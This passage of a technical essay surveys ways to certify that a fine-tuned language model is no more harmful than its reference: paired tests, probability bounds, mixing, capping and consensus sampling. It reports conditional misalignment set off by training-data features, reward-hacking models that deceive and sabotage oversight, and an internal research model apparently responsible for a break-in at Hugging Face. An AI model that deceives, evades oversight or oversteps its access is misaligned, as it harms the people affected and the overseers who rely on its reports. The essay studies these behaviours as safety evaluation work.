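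Training data doesn't have to consist of bad answers to cause broad misalignment. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat in its own reinforcement learning environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom studied the same effect at the UK AI Security Institute and reported low misalignment rates and fairly wide error bars in some experiments. When Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

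Testing Betley and colleagues' model on new coding requests would have revealed the flawed code but not the other changes in its behavior. A set of harmful requests might also have missed those changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a weaker tendency to refuse, and the prompts above mostly ask for nothing harmful. A small set of open-ended questions about the model's opinions and wishes would have worked. If 6% of answers to such questions are misaligned, the chance of seeing none in 100 answers is about 0.2%.

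Even those questions fail if the bad examples are only part of the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on such mixtures and asked each question twice, once on its own and once with some feature of the training data added.

| Training | Added feature | Misaligned, plain question | Misaligned, with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
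| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Answer as a Python string | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | A fishing trip in place of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A note that the answer is for a class | near zero | 7.1% |

The third row gives the result for a single question, and the other rows are averages over eight. In the last experiment, GPT-4o showed almost no effect. The second row qualifies Wang and colleagues' encouraging finding that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment after training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 during training that it was an evil assistant, so that it would associate the insecure code with that instruction. This reduced misalignment on plain questions, but the misalignment returned under harmless instructions,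 such as one to seek the truth.

A random sample of real prompts is a poor way to find such a problem. If 2% of users' prompts ask for a Python string, a misalignment rate of 22.3% on those prompts adds only 0.45 percentage points to the overall harm rate, and the model can correctly pass a test with a half-point margin. Testing 100 such prompts separately would produce about 22 misaligned answers. The developer has the training data, so one sensible precaution is to rewrite ordinary questions in the format and subject matter of that data and test them as a separate group. But it is hard to know in advance which features to copy. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activations on a question before tuning could predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards, which might help developers choose questions.

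Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. In seven runs with emergent misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average by the last checkpoint that looked safe. But a checkpoint counted as safe if it was not significantly worse than one trained on secure code. This rule has the same weakness as approving a model because no significant decline appeared, and it doesn't compare the checkpoint with the model before fine-tuning.

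### Bounds for a single prompt

One way to handle any uncertainty about the prompt distribution is to take a single prompt and bound the probability $p$ that the model responds to it harmfully. Sampling gives an upper bound, but if no sampled response is harmful, the lower bound is zero. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a lower bound that holds with certainty.

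They treat the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. The model supplies the exact probability of reaching any point in the tree. If a partial response is already harmful, every continuation counts as harmful, so its whole probability goes into the total. For any set $\mathcal H$ of separate harmful branches that the search has found,

$$\sum_{y\in\mathcal H}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\le p .$$

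The tree is far too large to search completely, so Nazeri and colleagues first explore the branches that are both probable and similar to harmful responses. They judge similarity using the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses. If this measure guides the search poorly, the bound will be small but still correct.

The table gives their results at temperature 1.0, which samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. The search considered only the ten most likely tokens at each step, and each method could generate about 1,000 tokens.

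| Model | Subject of the request | Certain lower bound | Upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Explosives | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Robbing a bank | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Breaking into Wi-Fi | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.2% |
| Phi-4 | Explosives, for peaceful use | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26.4% |

Plain sampling found no harmful response in any of these cases, so the search proved something new. But the gap between the bounds is very large, partly because 1,000 tokens are enough for only 12 to 70 full responses. The bounds also depend on the sampling settings. At temperature 0.2, the first lower bound drops to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. In three of the four cases, a response counted as harmful if it contained one of three listed words. That definition fits the rule that a harmful beginning can't become harmless, but a human reader might judge a response differently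 after reading the end.

To show that a tuned model is no worse than its reference on one prompt, a developer needs an upper limit for the tuned model and a lower one for the reference:

$$U_\theta(x)-L_{\text{ref}}(x)\le\varepsilon .$$

The new method improves only $L_{\text{ref}}$, which is so close to zero here that the improvement makes no practical difference. The smallest margin the developer could certify is 5.2 points, using the figures in the first row for both models. By the $3/n$ rule, a half-point margin requires about 600 responses from the tuned model with none harmful, and a margin of one in ten million requires 30 million. Comparing the two lower bounds doesn't show which model is more harmful, because a higher bound may only mean that the search went better. The developer can prove that the tuned model is worse if the tuned model's lower bound exceeds the reference's upper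 limit by more than the margin.

The tree could also give a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of a harmful response, which is one minus the total probability of all the complete harmless responses found. But 10,000 different refusals, each with a probability of one in a million, would account for only 1% of responses and leave an upper bound of 99%.

Angell and colleagues give up certainty and estimate $p$ instead. They alter the model's activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from this unsafe version, and reweight the results. In one variant, only the first few tokens come from the unsafe version, so the weights don't multiply over the whole response. They can estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. A developer could compare two models this way on many prompts. But if the unsafe version rarely produces the kind of harmful response that the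 tuned model tends to produce, the estimate will usually be too low. A simple rewording can also change $p$ by several orders of magnitude, so a developer can infer little about one wording from the result for another.

### Conversations and agents

Small differences in risk add up over a long conversation. Suppose the reference model has a 0.1% chance of a harmful response at each turn and the tuned model has a 0.15% chance. The difference per turn is 0.05 percentage points, well within a half-point margin. But over 50 independent turns, the chance of at least one harmful response is 4.9% for the reference model and 7.2% for the tuned one, a difference of about 2.4 points.

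*TRACE* (2026) uses the fact that the chance of harm in a conversation is at most the sum of the risks at each turn, whether or not the turns are independent. Here, the tuned model's chance of harm is therefore at most 7.5%. To compare the models, the developer also needs a lower limit for the reference model. Without independence, the best guaranteed limit is its largest risk at a single turn, 0.1%, so the difference in harm could be as high as 7.4 percentage points. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses a related problem. If each turn is known only to be safe with probability at least 99%, the guarantee for 50 turns falls to $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. The paper tightens this guarantee by using regularities in how conversations move between topics and how safety changes from turn to turn.

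A more direct solution is to make the whole conversation the unit of the paired test. The developer can't replay a recorded conversation, because the tuned model's early responses affect what the user says next. Each model therefore needs its own conversation with a simulated user, which Angell and colleagues also propose for extending their method. The certificate then depends on how realistic the simulated user is. This test also requires many more responses. If both models cause harm in 5% of conversations, independently of each other, their results differ in 9.5% of cases. A margin of half a percentage point then takes about 23,500 conversations with each model, or 2.35 million responses in total if each conversation has 50 turns.

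An agent, which carries out a task by using tools, may take steps that each look acceptable but are unacceptable as a whole. Reading a file and sending a message are both ordinary, but together they can leak a secret. A judge therefore has to see the full record of actions and their effects. If several agents share an environment and can influence one another, their runs aren't independent, so their joint run counts as a single observation.

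Testing an agent can itself do harm, because the agent acts on its own. The paired test assumed that developers can generate responses privately, with nobody acting on them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An internal research model was mainly responsible, and OpenAI attributes the break-in to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A developer can reduce this risk by testing agents in a copy of the environment with fake accounts and no outside connections. But the agent may behave differently there than with real tools, and then the certificate applies only to the copy.

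## When the test fails: falling back to or mixing with the reference model

A failed test does not show that the tuned model is more harmful than its reference. In the earlier example with 7,400 prompts and a half-point margin, a model exactly as harmful as its reference fails the test 20% of the time. But without a pass, the developer has no certificate for the tuned model and must choose between keeping the reference, training again, and deploying a mix of the two models.

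A developer who retrains the model needs new test prompts, unless they planned for several attempts. Testing the same model again on new prompts also counts as an attempt, because a bad model tested enough times will eventually pass.

### Keeping the reference

The reference model needs no test, since its harm difference from itself is zero. If the developer deploys the tuned model when it passes and the reference model when it fails, the only possible mistake is passing a bad tuned model, so the probability of a mistake stays at $\delta$.

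A fixed threshold offers no such fallback, because after a failed HC-RLHF test the base model may exceed the threshold too. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports a case where no setting met the limit. Its method samples 20 responses from a fixed model, here Llama-3.2-3B, and picks the one with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to about 17 lowered the average cost from −3.5 to −4.5, but no value of $\lambda$ could reach a limit of −5. Qwen needed a more permissive limit than Llama in the same experiments, 0.8 compared with −4. A limit taken from each model's own reference adjusts to such differences automatically.

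Falling back is easiest when the reference model is already deployed, since nothing changes for users. If the reference is a starting model that nobody has deployed, it still satisfies the relative constraint, but someone has to decide whether its harm rate is acceptable.

### Using the tuned model for some of the answers

The simplest compromise is to answer each prompt with the tuned model with probability $w$ and with the reference otherwise. The average cost of this mixture is $wJ_C(\pi_\theta)+(1-w)J_C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and subtracting the reference's cost gives

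$$\Delta_{\text{mix}}=w\,\Delta(\theta).$$

Mixing does not help with a zero margin, because any positive weight $w$ on the tuned model breaks the constraint if the tuned model does. With a positive margin $\varepsilon$, the developer can choose $w$ from the result of the failed test. If the test gave an upper limit $U$ on the harm difference $\Delta(\theta)$, and $U$ is above $\varepsilon$, the developer sets $w=\varepsilon/U$. The mixture then exceeds the margin only if $\Delta(\theta)$ is above $U$, which happens with probability at most $\delta$, so the mixture is certified without a new test.

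For example, if there are 7,400 prompts and the two models differ on 3% of them, the allowance for uncertainty is 0.33 points. If the measured difference is 0.47 points, $U$ is 0.80 points and the tuned model fails the test at a margin of 0.5 points. The developer can still use it for 62.5% of answers and get 62.5% of the gain in average helpfulness.

A user who repeats a request can undo much of this. If the service chooses a model anew for each request, a user who tries three times has about a 95% chance of reaching the tuned model at least once. Assigning each user permanently to one model prevents this, but then five users in eight get a model that may be 0.8 points more harmful than the reference.

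Choosing the model by topic is often better than choosing at random. The developer tests each category separately, uses the tuned model where it passes and keeps the reference elsewhere. Each category now passes or fails alone, so the chances of a mistake add up and the tests need a correction, which the rule requiring a pass in every category did not. With ten categories, the developer would test each at 0.5% instead of 5%, which takes about 14,000 prompts per category instead of 7,400 for the half-point margin. The test should group prompts with the same automatic classifier that the service will use, so that the classifier's errors count in the result.

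### Capping how much more likely a response can become

A random mixture treats all the tuned model's responses alike. The method in *Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster and colleagues, restricts only those that tuning has made much more likely. For a cap $k$, it defines

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\;k\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\}}{N_k(x)},$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all responses. With a very small $k$ the cap applies to every response, and dividing by $N_k$ gives back the reference model. With a very large $k$ it applies to none, which leaves the tuned model. A cap on the probability ratio limits harm because it limits how far harmful responses can grow, though after the division the limit on the ratio is $k/N_k$.

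The earlier example with three responses shows the effect. The tuned model here is the one trained on helpfulness alone.

| Model | Refusal | Careful help | Harmful help | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 0.60 |
| Cap of 0.5 | 46.2% | 43.0% | 10.8% | 0.65 |
| Cap of 1 | 30.1% | 55.9% | 14.0% | 0.84 |
| Cap of 2 | 24.4% | 53.0% | 22.7% | 0.98 |
| Tuned | 21.5% | 46.7% | 31.8% | 1.10 |

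A random mixture with the same 14.0% rate of harm would use the tuned model for 18% of answers and earn an average reward of only 0.69. The cap does better because harmful help is the response that tuning increased most. But the cap does not measure harm, so if tuning had increased a harmless response most, the cap would have restricted that one instead.

To choose $k$, the developer collects $n$ responses from the reference model on prompts that played no part in training, and labels each as harmful ($\ell_i=1$) or not ($\ell_i=0$). For each candidate cap, every response gets the weight $v_i=\pi_k(y_i\mid x_i)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)$, so that the old responses stand in for new ones. The cap passes if

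$$\frac{\sum_i v_i\,\ell_i+v_{\max}}{\sum_i v_i+v_{\max}}\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable harm rate. The extra $v_{\max}$ is the largest weight that any response could have. It adds an imaginary harmful response with that weight, as a precaution about the next real one.

The search starts with the smallest cap and moves up, stopping before the first failure because harm need not rise steadily with $k$. Suppose the reference model gives harmful responses 10% of the time and one kind of useful answer 5% of the time, and otherwise refuses. Tuning raises the harmful responses to 20% and the useful answers to 50%. A cap of 2 gives a harm rate of 33%, higher than either model's. If the limit is 25%, the search stops below that cap, even though the tuned model's own rate of 20% is acceptable.

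The developer then produces answers from $\pi_k$ by rejection sampling. The developer can draw a response from the tuned model and keep it with probability $\min\{1,\,k\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta\}$, drawing again after each rejection. When the cap $k$ is below 1, drawing from the reference and keeping the response with probability $\min\{1,\,\pi_\theta/(k\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\}$ is quicker. In the example, a cap of 1 takes 1.4 draws per answer on average. The developer can use the same two models under different limits without retraining.

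### What the theorem promises

Choosing the cap from the data creates a familiar problem, since the developer tends to pick a cap whose harm the sample understates. The theorem accounts for this with a stability term:

$$\text{average harm rate}\le\alpha+\max\{\alpha,\,1-\alpha\}\,\nu .$$

Here $\nu$ is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration response replaces another. If $\alpha$ is 10% and $\nu$ is 2%, the bound is 11.8%. Keeping the bound less than half a point above $\alpha$ would require $\nu$ below about 0.56%. The theorem takes $\nu$ as given.

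This is the weaker guarantee described earlier, which bounds only the expected risk, so a single run can still end well above the limit. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues say are intractable in practice, and they estimate $v_{\max}$ from the largest weights in a sample.

Long responses make this worse, for the same reason they make importance weights degenerate. Suppose the two models' distributions over whole responses overlap by only 1%, so that $N_k$ is 0.01 at a cap of 1. The largest weight is then 100, and an answer takes 100 draws on average. With 1,000 calibration responses, the imaginary harmful response carries about 9% of the total weight, so the cap would fail under any limit below 9% even if the reference had produced no harmful responses.

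### Setting the limit relative to the reference

For a guarantee relative to the reference, $\alpha$ should be the reference's harm rate plus the margin. The developer can only estimate that rate, and an overestimate would make $\alpha$ too high, so it is safer to use a lower confidence limit calculated on separate prompts. If 10% of 5,000 reference responses are harmful, the lower 95% confidence limit is 9.3%, so a margin of 2 points gives an $\alpha$ of 11.3%.

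Setting $\alpha$ exactly at the reference's own rate leaves almost no room. At the smallest cap every weight is 1, and the test becomes

$$\frac{\text{number of harmful responses}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

If the reference model's true rate of harmful responses is 10%, $\alpha$ is 10%, and the sample has 1,000 responses, the reference passes the test only when 99 or fewer of them are harmful. This happens slightly less than half the time. Otherwise no cap passes and the developer keeps the reference. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it assumes that some cap always passes. When a cap does pass, the harmful share of the sample is usually below the reference's true rate, so the apparent room for a more helpful model comes partly from luck.

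A positive margin solves this only if it is large compared with the sampling error. For a reference rate of 3% and a margin of half a percentage point, the developer needs about 11,000 labelled responses to put the limit three standard errors above the reference's expected result.

### Experiments with policy control

Prinster and colleagues did not test policy control on harmful responses from a chat model. In their first test, a statistical model chose which examples to learn from in three tables of data, and policy control kept the share of forbidden choices to the 20% limit. In the second, they searched for the maximum of a two-dimensional function while trying to stay out of a forbidden region. Policy control kept violations well below the 40% limit, while the standard method exceeded it at all three settings they tried.

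Only the third test used a language model, a version of Pythia with 14 million parameters. It proposed improvements to sequences of 32 symbols in an imitation of biological design, where sequences that break certain rules are invalid. Without policy control, the share of invalid sequences quickly rose above 80%. With it, the share stayed near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% slightly improved the final result, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. These limits are far looser than anyone would set for harm, and the model is hundreds of times smaller than those in most of the safety experiments above.

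The paper also tests a related method on medical question answering. The method removes claims with confidence scores below a threshold from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. In the test, the share of false claims among those left stayed within the limit. The method doesn't change the model, mix it with another, or compare it with a reference model.

### Responses that both models would give

Policy control needs harm labels for calibration. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that works without these labels by accepting a response only if several models give it a similar probability. The method is designed to protect against harms that no inspection can find, such as messages hidden in ordinary text, and against a model that might be malicious.

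With two models, the algorithm picks one at random and draws a response $y$ from it. If the models give this response probabilities $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$, it accepts the response with a probability equal to the smaller of these divided by their average. The chance of drawing and accepting $y$ is then

$$\frac{p_1(y)+p_2(y)}{2}\cdot\frac{\min\{p_1(y),p_2(y)\}}{\big(p_1(y)+p_2(y)\big)/2}=\min\{p_1(y),\,p_2(y)\}.$$

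Adding this up over all harmful responses gives at most the harm rate of the safer model. The result holds on every prompt and for any definition of harm, so errors by a judge and changes in the mix of prompts don't affect it. If the algorithm rejects the response, it abstains. The probability that it abstains is the total variation distance between the models, which is one minus their overlap.

This seems to satisfy even a zero margin without any test. But no response becomes more likely than under the reference, so the result can't be more helpful than the reference either, provided that abstaining counts as no help and no response counts as less helpful than abstaining. In the three-response example, it abstains 28.5% of the time and its average reward is 0.60, the same as the reference's. A developer who trusts the reference might as well deploy it. A single round is useful mainly when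 nobody knows which of the two models is safer.

More rounds allow some improvement. With up to $R$ draws before abstaining, the harm rate is at most $R$ times the safer model's, and the chance of abstaining is $(1 - \text{overlap})^R$. In the example, two rounds give a harm rate of 12.9%, an average reward of 0.77 and abstention on 8% of prompts. With unlimited rounds, the algorithm never abstains, and its responses have the same distribution as under policy control with a cap of 1. For more than two models, Kalai and colleagues bound the harm rate by $R$ times the average harm rate of the $s$ safest models. The user chooses $s$ but doesn't need to know which models are the safest.

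The weakness is again a lack of overlap. Suppose two models differ only in how often they pick the first of two equivalent phrasings, one 50% of the time and the other 60%. After 200 independent choices their overlap is about 15%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.1%. Real models may overlap more, because a model that starts in one style tends to continue in it. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for short or tightly specified answers. They also suggest having a small trusted model write the answer using hints from larger ones.

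The main test used images from Janus-Pro-7B, with three sources for each of 30 prompts. Two sources were ordinary, and the third hid a credit card number in the picture. With one round, the method never returned an image with a hidden number, but it abstained on 37% of prompts. With four rounds, it again returned no such image and never abstained. With only 30 prompts, the 95% interval for the failure rate still reaches 12%. The test was also easy, because the third source gave its own image a probability of one and all others zero.

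*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that always answers. If every round fails, it takes the rejected responses with the highest acceptance probabilities, scores each by the probability that the models most in favour of it assign to it, and returns the one with the highest score. In simulations, the variant returned a response from a safe model 77% of the time, compared with 13% for the original. Most of that difference comes from counting abstentions against the original, which abstained 76% of the time. About half of the answers the original did give came from safe models. The simulations measured only which model an answer came from, not whether the answer was harmful.

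The variant is a poor fit for a tuned model and its reference. Its safety property requires fewer than half of the models to be unsafe, so with only two models, both must be safe. Its bound on harm also includes the chance that every round fails. With an overlap of 15% and ten rounds, every round fails on about 20% of prompts, and the bound doesn't limit harm on those prompts.

### Reranking the reference's answers

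A developer can also set the tuned model aside and try to get more helpful answers from the reference. The best-of-20 method mentioned above, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), finds the weight on harm, $\lambda$, from the reference's responses, using the same dual function as Huang and colleagues. The LARA experiments used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, recalculated $\lambda$ on 10,000 resampled versions of this data, and took the 97.5th percentile as a cautious estimate. For a relative constraint, the threshold would be the reference's average cost plus the margin.

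On Llama-3.2-3B, a threshold of −4 gave an average cost of −4.13, and an 8-billion-parameter model also met its threshold. But GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings of the responses hardly changed with $\lambda$. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o-mini not separating helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73. That is possible, but it leaves little evidence of reduced harm other than the cost models' scores.

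LARA's theorem bounds the error in $\lambda$ but does not directly bound the harm of the final answers. It is also extremely loose. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, a $\lambda$ of at most 1 and a KL weight of 1, the theorem applies only if an error term is below 0.5. That term is about 345 with 20 responses per prompt, and getting it below 0.5 would take nearly 10 million responses per prompt.

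### Withholding uncertain answers

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a method for deciding separately for each answer whether to release it. The method is meant for a specialised model, for example in a hospital, that keeps learning while in use and has a fixed error budget. The model answers each question several times, and the share of answers that agree measures its confidence. An automatic rule, such as a check of a dosage or a legal citation, later shows whether the answer was acceptable.

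For each of 15 confidence thresholds, an imaginary gambler bets that the error rate among answers above it is within the budget. The system uses the lowest threshold for which the gambler has won enough. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the error rate among released answers never exceeds the budget by more than a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. The guarantee assumes that errors become more common as confidence falls and that the model doesn't change too quickly.

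No run exceeded its budget in 480 replays of recorded answers or in 100 replays from five live tests. The live tests used four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which continued to train between rounds. At the budgets Khosravi and Huo highlight, between 5% and 25%, the system released about 53% of recorded answers on average. When they deliberately put the questions in unfavourable orders, it released nothing in 9 of 16 cases, although they describe the method as "non-refusing".

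The budget is absolute, so the method would need changes to support a comparison with a reference. It could send the withheld prompts to the reference model, where the harm difference is zero, and bet on the difference between the two models for the rest. This would require grading both models' answers. A judge of harm is also much less reliable than a fixed rule that can check a dosage, and Khosravi and Huo leave imperfect judges to future work.

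### What each option needs

| Option | Model probabilities | Judgements of harm | Extra work per answer | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | No | None | None | Harm difference of zero |
| Random mixture | No | Those from the failed test | None | Within a positive margin, with probability $1-\delta$ |
| Conformal policy control | From both models | Labels for the reference's responses | Repeated draws | Average harm over repeated runs, plus a stability term |
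| Consensus sampling | From both models | None | Up to $R$ draws; may abstain | At most $R$ times the safer model's harm |
| LARA | No | Cost scores for every candidate answer | 20 draws | None for the harm of the final answers |
| Conformal selective acting | No | A check of each answer | Several draws; withholds some answers | Fixed error budget, with probability $1-2\delta$ |

Developers who tune a model through another company's API may lack access to its probabilities, which rules out policy control and consensus sampling. Those who have access must keep both models running, with enough spare capacity for rejected draws. The random mixture needs much less computing capacity and has the clearest certificate, but it loses the most helpfulness at a given level of harm.

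A capped or reranked model is still a model, so the developer can put it through the paired test too. For example, the developer could plan in advance to test caps of 0.5, 1 and 2 and then the tuned model itself, each at the full 5% level, and deploy the last version to pass before the first failure. As with ranked candidates, the overall failure probability stays at 5%, and the certificate covers one particular model instead of an average over runs. Low caps are also easier to test precisely. With a cap of 0.5 in the example, the sampler keeps its first draw from the reference 93% of the time. If that draw also serves as the reference's answer in the test, the two answers are identical on those prompts and add no noise to the comparison.
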